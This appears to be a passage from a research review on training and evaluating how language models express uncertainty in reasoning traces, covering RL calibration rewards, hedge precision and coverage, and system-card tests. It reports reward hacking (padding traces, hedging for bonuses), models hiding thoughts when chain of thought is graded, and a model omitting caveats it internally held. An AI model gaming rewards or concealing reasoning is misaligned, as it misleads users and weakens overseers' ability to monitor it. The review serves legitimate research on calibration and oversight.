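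Better evidence comes from comparing the model's token probabilities before and after training. Rewarding the final confidence figure greatly changed the probabilities of its digits but hardly changed those of individual reasoning tokens, although there are so many reasoning tokens that these small shifts still made up most of the total change. Marker training also altered the tokens on either side of the marker, and it changed the hidden states in the later layers much more. Rewarding the final figure therefore seems to have mainly taught the model to write a better figure.

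The model's wording and its stated confidence can still agree. In one published example, the model writes that it isn't sure whether Spanish Town was ever the capital of Jamaica, answers 1704 when the correct year is 1534, and gives a confidence of 0.05. In another, it places a French film in Belgium without expressing doubt and gives its wrong conclusion a confidence of 0.9.

### A second figure, for the reasoning

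In RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee published in October 2026, the prompt calls for a reasoning rating only after the answer. The rating covers the whole trace, so it can't show doubt about a particular step.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. It penalizes a gap between the reasoning and answer ratings when the answer is right, and a high reasoning rating when the answer is wrong. A model that reaches the right answer through a bad argument therefore gets the highest reward by rating both at 1.

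The two penalties have weights of 0.4 and 0.15 in the main experiments. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best ratings are about 0.47 for the answer and 0.34 for the reasoning. Weights this small lower the best answer rating only slightly, so the lower target can't explain much of the improvement in calibration. The extra penalty may instead have brought an overconfident model's ratings down to the target faster.

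Lee and Lee removed each penalty in turn from the training of Qwen2.5-7B and tested the results on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

| Penalties used | Answers right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (same as RLCR) | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Gap between ratings, right answers only | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High reasoning rating, wrong answers only | 47.1% | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Both | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

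Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave the best calibration. But that penalty doesn't connect the model's rating of its reasoning to its rating of its answer, and the model can avoid it by always rating its reasoning at zero. The answer ratings still improved, which suggests that learning to give one low rating made the model more willing to give another. The penalty that connects the two ratings barely changed calibration.

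In another check, Lee and Lee shuffled the trained model's confidence ratings among its answers. Calibration error rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly better than RLCR's 0.20. They point out that the unshuffled ratings did better, so the ratings carry some information about individual answers. A small part of the advantage over RLCR survived the shuffle, and that part must come from the overall spread of ratings.

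They also had a language model judge the reasoning. They report that RL-ARC produced the largest drop in right answers backed by wrong or irrelevant reasoning, but caution that such a judge makes mistakes.

### Attaching confidence to single steps

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to rewarding doubt at individual steps. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, reasons privately and then writes out a solution in steps, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The researchers knew only whether the final answer was right, so they combined the scores into one and applied a Brier reward to it.

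The model's confidence in the whole solution can be calculated by multiplying its confidence in each step. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which could be a fair estimate for a solution that is probably wrong even though every step sounds fairly safe. Another method is to use the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence. To reach 11% this way, the model has to rate its weakest step at 11%, so it has an incentive to single out a weak step.

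GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct in solutions to 100 very hard mathematics problems, using the final answer as a guide. The confidence figures for the steps separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with multiplication, and 0.79 after training with the minimum.

This is a real gain from a reward that uses no information about which step was wrong. But because the reward depends on the lowest confidence across steps, it doesn't determine which step the model should mark as doubtful. If a solution has a 30% chance of being right, putting 0.3 on any one step earns the same reward. The test also pooled steps from different problems, so it doesn't show whether the model can find the mistake within a failed solution.

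Wu and colleagues deliberately left out the reasoning trace because a single confidence score can't describe a step that correctly identifies an earlier mistake. Such a step calls for high confidence that the mistake is real but lower confidence in the solution.

They also looked at the critic, a network their training algorithm uses to predict, at each token, whether the answer will be right. The critic's estimate fell when the model ran into a contradiction, but not at the earlier step where it made the mistake. Written doubt that followed a signal like this would tend to come late.

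### Finding the step that deserves doubt

To reward doubt in the right place, a trainer needs to know which steps are wrong. This is fairly easy when a program can check the claims. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has the model write its trace in a fixed structure, extracts each claim, and checks it against rules or a solver. The reasoning reward is a weighted average over the claims. No comparable check exists for a date that neither the model nor the trainer has a record of.

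*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tries to learn where a solution first went wrong from final outcomes alone. At each step, it labels the trace so far as sound or flawed, because the steps after a mistake inherit it. Training could then reward doubt expressed just after the first flawed step and penalize doubt expressed while the trace was still sound.

Models can exploit step-level rewards too. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence of a trace +1 if a checking model finds it faithful to a source text and −1 if not. The trained models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the researchers had to add a penalty based on each sentence's similarity to an earlier one. A bonus for hedging would encourage the same behavior, because a model could easily repeat "I may be wrong about this" and a checker would have little basis for marking it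 wrong.

Other methods use the model's own certainty. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) probes the model at each step for its accuracy A and confidence C, and scores the step as 1.5AC + 0.5A − C. A step scores 1 if the model is sure of a right answer, −1 if it is sure of a wrong one, and 0 if it has no answer yet and isn't confident. This favours uncertainty over false confidence, but the probe measures confidence directly, so the model isn't rewarded for expressing doubt in words.

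*ETR* (2026) rewards traces in which the entropy of the next-token predictions tends to fall from one step to the next. This encourages a model to resolve its doubts, but a well-founded "wait" that raises the entropy counts against the trace until later steps lower the entropy again. *InfoDensity* (2026) found that changes in entropy predicted whether a single step was correct only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. However, correct traces ended with much lower entropy than incorrect ones.

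None of these methods rewards a model for writing down a doubt at the step that needs it.

### More hedging without a reward for it

Traces can also become more tentative when the reward is for something other than marking doubt. In *CEDAR-GRPO* (August 2026), Salimi, Parnian and colleagues trained four small models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. A language model graded each trace on how many of the observations it accounted for and on whether it reasoned from the evidence towards an explanation. These two grades counted equally with the correctness of the answer.

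The researchers also considered rewarding expressions of uncertainty, but decided against it because a model could earn the reward by hedging more without reasoning any better. Hedging increased even without that reward. Traces from a distilled 7B DeepSeek model averaged 0.87 hedges before training, 0.92 after training on correctness alone, and 1.37 after training with all three rewards. The traces also covered more rival explanations and more often included reasons for rejecting them.

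Averaged across all four models, accuracy on unseen tasks was 2.7 points higher than when only correctness was rewarded. A model that weighs several explanations has more occasions to write "probably", so the extra hedges may reflect real comparisons. But Salimi and colleagues counted hedges per trace, without dividing by length, and their list includes words such as "often" and "generally". They also didn't compare the hedges with the model's internal confidence.

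A trace gets 0 for direction if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, as the Serra trace would have done if the model had started from 1961. But the grade is based only on the text, so a model that had already settled on an answer could still get full marks by writing its evidence first.

### Teaching the wording alone

The possibility that a model will learn to write the right words without reasoning any differently is the main objection to rewarding the wording of a trace. Models fine-tuned on other models' traces already show that text can sound cautious without matching internal doubt, and the words themselves are easy to change. The developers of the language model Mellum2 wanted its direct-answer version to stop thinking aloud, so they reduced the reward for right answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". According to the *Mellum2 Technical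 Report* (2026), the average mathematics response ended up with 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the measures to shorten responses. Much of this came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21. A reward in the opposite direction could presumably add such words just as easily. (The developers did not apply the penalty to the version that writes a reasoning trace.)

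Rewarding the content of a reasoning trace, including its hedges, can teach a model to hide thoughts that would lower its reward, which makes the trace less useful for oversight. OpenAI therefore has a policy against directly grading traces when it trains reasoning models.

Developers have sometimes accidentally exposed traces to the graders that set the reward. OpenAI discovered that this had happened in some training runs for recent models, but its analysis found no clear sign that the traces had become less informative. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis. Anthropic has reported similar accidents, including one that exposed about 8% of traces in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic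 repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its procedures after an earlier error.

The objection applies less to Guo and colleagues' marker than to a plain bonus for hedging, because the points for using the marker depend on whether the answer is right. Marking a right answer lowers the reward by 1.5 points, so a model can't gain by marking its high-confidence answers. It can still score well by marking every question that looks hard, and the reward is the same whether a doubt about the World Cup is real or invented.

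Developers who never reward the wording of a reasoning trace may avoid one kind of distortion, but the trace can still leave out what matters. *Do models say what they learn?* reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning learned to follow a rule but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

Training can also reward doubt outside the trace. Wu and colleagues' model gives its confidence figures in the written solution, which the user sees. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains the model to output its confidence directly as a number, without expressing it in text. Either method would still affect the trace, because training on an output changes the reasoning that leads to it, but the model would get no extra reward for sounding doubtful in the trace.

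## How to score uncertainty inside a reasoning trace

If an evaluation gives a bonus for every hedge, a model can earn it by hedging everywhere, so the score also has to depend on which answers the model hedges. Two measures capture most of this: precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and coverage, the share of wrong answers that are hedged.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. The table compares four ways it might hedge in its traces.

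| Traces with a hedge | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| 40 at random, on average | 16 | 24 | 40% | 40% |
| 40, mostly on errors | 30 | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| One, on an error | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2.5% |

Hedging on every answer catches every error, but the precision equals the error rate, so the hedges don't show a reader which answers to check. If 40 answers are wrong, hedging on only one of them gives perfect precision but misses the other 39.

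Precision also depends on how hard the questions are. The model in the third row hedges on 75% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones. If it hedged at the same rates on an easier test with only 10 wrong answers in 100, it would hedge on about 7.5 wrong answers and 15 right ones, and its precision would fall to 33%. The share of right answers hedged is therefore better than precision for comparing results across tests. An evaluation should also report accuracy, because if a model hedges on everything, its precision rises as it gets more answers wrong.

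### Counting hedges, or grading only the answer

Salimi and colleagues described their traces by counting hedges. If the model that hedges on everything writes three hedges in each of its 100 traces, it scores 300, while the model that hedges on 40 answers scores 40 if it writes one each time. Rewarding the count would favour the first model by more than seven to one. Hedges are also a rough guide to doubt. A model may write "approximately", which counts as a hedge, beside a rounded number it is sure of, whereas "I don't recall this commission" expresses doubt but contains none of the expressions on their list.

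Grading only the final answers has the opposite fault, because it misses doubt that appears only in the traces. If two models give the same 100 answers without a hedge, but one model's traces mark 30 of its 40 errors as guesses, both models get the same score. Grading only the traces would miss whether the user learns of the doubt. If 6 of those 30 errors were instead also marked as guesses in the final answers, coverage (the share of errors marked as guesses) would be 75% in the traces and 15% in the answers. Both figures belong in the results.

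### How hedges score in practice

*Wrong with Confidence* reports figures of this kind for final answers. In that paper, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. The hedges were therefore informative, but only 24.7% of the wrong answers were hedged.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took claims that two models presented as their own knowledge and sorted them by wording. When the models wrote "not sure" or "possibly", about 70% of the claims were wrong. By the paper's counts, those hedges covered about 7% of the errors made by a Qwen-based model and 17% of those made by a Llama-based one. If "I believe" and "likely" also count as hedges, coverage rises to 14% and 41%, but the share of hedged claims that were wrong falls to 64% and 56%. An evaluator's choice of phrases can therefore change the result considerably.

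How much precision matters depends on how people respond to false alarms, which here are hedges on correct contributions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a task. When the researchers hedged every wrong contribution and no right ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the right ones hardly changed. When the hedges instead followed the system's own uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong contributions and 13 on right ones. Acceptance of those 13 right contributions fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell only from 57% to 41%. None of the differences with this second kind of hedging was statistically significant, so false alarms may do less harm than these figures suggest.

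### A whole trace or a single step

A trace can have hundreds of steps, so the evaluator has to decide what a hedge applies to. The simplest rule, calling a trace doubtful if it contains any hedge, flags long traces more often than short ones. If 2% of steps contain a stray "maybe", the rule will flag 18% of ten-step traces and 87% of hundred-step traces.

Scoring each step separately avoids this problem and can reveal changes that an average hides. In the traces that Gani and colleagues studied, the match between tone and internal confidence weakened slightly towards the end for the distilled DeepSeek model and improved for QwQ-32B. Whether steps or whole traces are scored also affects how closely tone and confidence seem to agree. With DeepConf, the measure based on token probabilities, the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.631 across whole traces and 0.445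 across steps. The correlation across traces may be higher partly because a hard question can lower both decisiveness and confidence throughout a trace.

Scoring by step also has a drawback, because most steps don't matter to the answer. It would be better to score the claims the answer depends on. In the Serra trace, these are mainly the date of the commission and the dates of his thrown-lead works. A hedge on either should earn credit, but a hedge on Serra's birth year should not, because the model had that fact and the answer's weakness was elsewhere.

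### Correctness or internal confidence

An evaluation that scores hedges against correctness has to allow for honest hedges on claims that turn out to be correct. If a model hedges when it is 50% sure, half of its hedged claims should be wrong, so its precision, the share of hedges that fall on errors, should be 50%. Requiring 100% precision would reward the model for hedging only when it was certain of being wrong.

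The score therefore has to account for how the model words its hedges. In the example, the model that hedged on 40 answers got 25% of those right and 83% of the rest. "This is a guess" would suit the hedged answers, but "probably" would overstate their chance of being right, even though both phrases give the same precision and coverage.

Scoring hedges against the model's internal confidence, by contrast, gives full marks to a false claim that the model believes and states firmly. An evaluation can use both standards to separate honest mistakes from guesses presented as knowledge. The model in the example made ten errors without hedging. If it gives the same wrong answer to seven of those questions every time they are asked, those seven are honest mistakes. If its answers to the other three vary widely from run to run, it was presenting guesses as knowledge.

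Some honesty tests already use a model's own belief as the standard. In MASK, which appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, evaluators ask a model what it believes, then check whether it contradicts itself under pressure from a user or from its instructions. An evaluator could adapt this to guessing by asking for the Serra date in twenty fresh runs, then checking whether a trace expresses more certainty than the spread of dates supports.

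### Doubt that the model resolves

A simple precision score would count the "wait" in DeepSeek's square-root problem as a false alarm if the final answer was right. Training on that score would discourage the model from checking its work.

One remedy is to label each doubt as open or closed at the end of the trace and to compute precision and coverage from the open ones. The hard part is deciding what closes a doubt. A substitution or a search result closes it because anyone can repeat the check. A sentence such as "I'm fairly sure it was 2005" doesn't close it without independent support. Under this rule, the doubt about the Mylopoulos date would have stayed open despite the list of fellows.

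Raising a doubt and then resolving it should probably earn no credit in itself. Otherwise a model could gain credit by questioning and confirming sums it already gets right reliably. If the check does find a mistake, the better answer already raises the model's score.

### Questions with a known gap

Scoring is easier when the evaluator knows in advance what information the model lacks. AbstentionBench does this by deleting context that a question needs. To test for missing facts, an evaluator can ask about events after the model's training data ended. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, so without a search tool the model has no information about who won a prize awarded that August.

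Each such question needs a partner of the same form that the model can answer, such as one about an earlier winner of the same prize. Hedging on the August question then counts as a hit, and hedging on its partner counts as a false alarm, so a model gains nothing by hedging on both. However, a recent date may signal that the answer is unknown, and a model could learn to hedge whenever it sees such a date instead of recognizing what it doesn't know. Obscure facts from before the cutoff make a harder test. The evaluator would ask about each fact many times, keep the questions that the model always gets right and those on which its answers vary, and match the two groups for subject and wording.

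OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search but has no search tool. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Checking the reasoning trace for the same acknowledgment would show whether a model that fails had noticed the missing tool.

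Questions known to lack necessary context can also show when a model's hedging has little to do with what is missing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question left out necessary context and on 22.3% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Labelling biographies sentence by sentence

*Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026), a short AAAI-26 paper, applies several of these ideas to traces. In its experiments, DeepSeek distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters wrote biographies. A single biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may know some and guess others.

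A language model first sorts the sentences of each trace into factual reasoning and planning, such as a remark about how to structure the biography. Xu discards the planning to remove hedges that aren't about facts. The language model then labels each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, based on its wording. Next, the method splits both the trace and the biography into atomic facts, which are single claims such as a birthplace, and checks each one against Wikipedia. Finally, it matches every fact in the biography to the sentences in the trace that support it. This shows where doubt was lost, for example when a trace says that someone was "maybe" born in Ohio and the biography simply says Ohio.

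The models included high-certainty facts in their biographies more often than doubtful ones, but the difference was small, so they often included claims they had marked as doubtful in the trace. The certainty labels agreed somewhat with correctness, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and reports them without figures, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

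Deleting facts that rested on speculation or low certainty could make a biography more accurate, but it also removed true facts. Xu also asked the models to judge their own facts. They were more easily misled when they saw the full trace than when they saw the fact alone, perhaps because the trace also contained the arguments that led them to it. But a small classifier with half a billion parameters did best when it saw the fact together with its matching sentences. The matching sentences therefore seem to contain useful information that a model can miss in the full trace.

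Some of the classifier's success came from differences in how specific the claims were, since general claims are more likely to be true. "She was an actress" is more likely to be right than a birth date, with or without a hedge. Comparing hedged and unhedged claims of one type, such as birth years, would separate how informative the hedge is from how easy the claim is to get right.

The method also may give no credit for honest admissions of ignorance in a trace. For example, "I don't remember where she studied" makes no claim about the person that Wikipedia could confirm. An evaluator could fix this by recording each admission, asking the model for that fact repeatedly, and counting the admission as accurate if the answers vary widely.

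### What developers currently score

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model has to answer from memory. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones, and an abstention counts as zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure.

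In the earlier example, a model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers would score 20. If it abstained on the 40 answers it had hedged, it would have 50 right and 10 wrong, and would score 40. But if it wrote those doubts only in its traces, it would still score 20.

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers. The two increases nearly cancelled out, as they would if the model had started answering questions it had about an even chance of getting right.

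*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. The summary calls this well calibrated, but the two rates aren't enough to show that, because the model might have known many of the answers it withheld. Making it answer those questions would show what share it would have got wrong, which is the precision of its abstentions.

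OpenAI's card instead uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. A model that declined to answer would make neither kind of error, so abstaining scores as well as answering correctly. A lower error rate could mean that a model gets more facts right or that it makes fewer claims. OpenAI's description of the two measures doesn't distinguish firm errors from hedged ones.

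Both companies also have models read traces, though for other purposes. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought for misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work. Anthropic's automated audit rates "unfaithful thinking", meaning thinking text that would surprise someone who had seen only the output, in a way that matters. A trace in which the model calls 1961 a guess, followed by an answer that states it as fact, might well qualify. But the rating covers surprises of every kind and comes from staged scenarios, not factual questions with an answer key, so it can't measure the precision or coverage of doubt.

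Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. A second model used it to look for places where Mythos 5.1's hidden states differed from what it wrote. One pattern it found was that Mythos 5.1 "thinks some caveat matters, but leaves it out of its response". Monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of Mythos 5.1, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections on honesty and on how well the model can control its chain of thought.

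Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its thinking, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability could write hedges to please a grader. Comparing its traces with the spread of its answers under repeated sampling would help detect this, because the spread doesn't depend on how doubtful a trace sounds.

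### When outsiders see only a summary

Outside researchers can apply all of these measures to open models, but some developers show only summaries of their models' traces. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35.4% of the summarized traces they studied, compared with 17.7% of the full ones. Summarizing may have removed hedges, but differences between models could also explain the whole gap. The summarized and full traces came from different models, and the share of traces without hedges ranged from 1% to 53% among the three models with summaries.

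Researchers could test how summarizing affects the doubts in a trace by taking full traces from an open model, having another model summarize them, and counting how many unresolved doubts remain in the summaries. The result would apply only to that summarizer, since each company uses its own.

Measuring internal confidence requires even more access. Even Gani and colleagues' sampling measure, which needs only text, requires the evaluator to restart the model partway through its trace. According to Anthropic's card, outside users generally can't make Claude Opus 4.6 or later Anthropic models continue a partly written response. These users can still ask the question many times and measure the spread of final answers, but this gives the model's confidence only at the start of the trace.

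A developer could make up for much of this without releasing its traces. For each question in a public test, it could publish the final answer and a label for whether the trace ended with an unresolved doubt and, if so, which claim the doubt concerned. Outsiders could then calculate precision and coverage, though they would have to trust the labels unless an independent evaluator could check a sample against the full traces.
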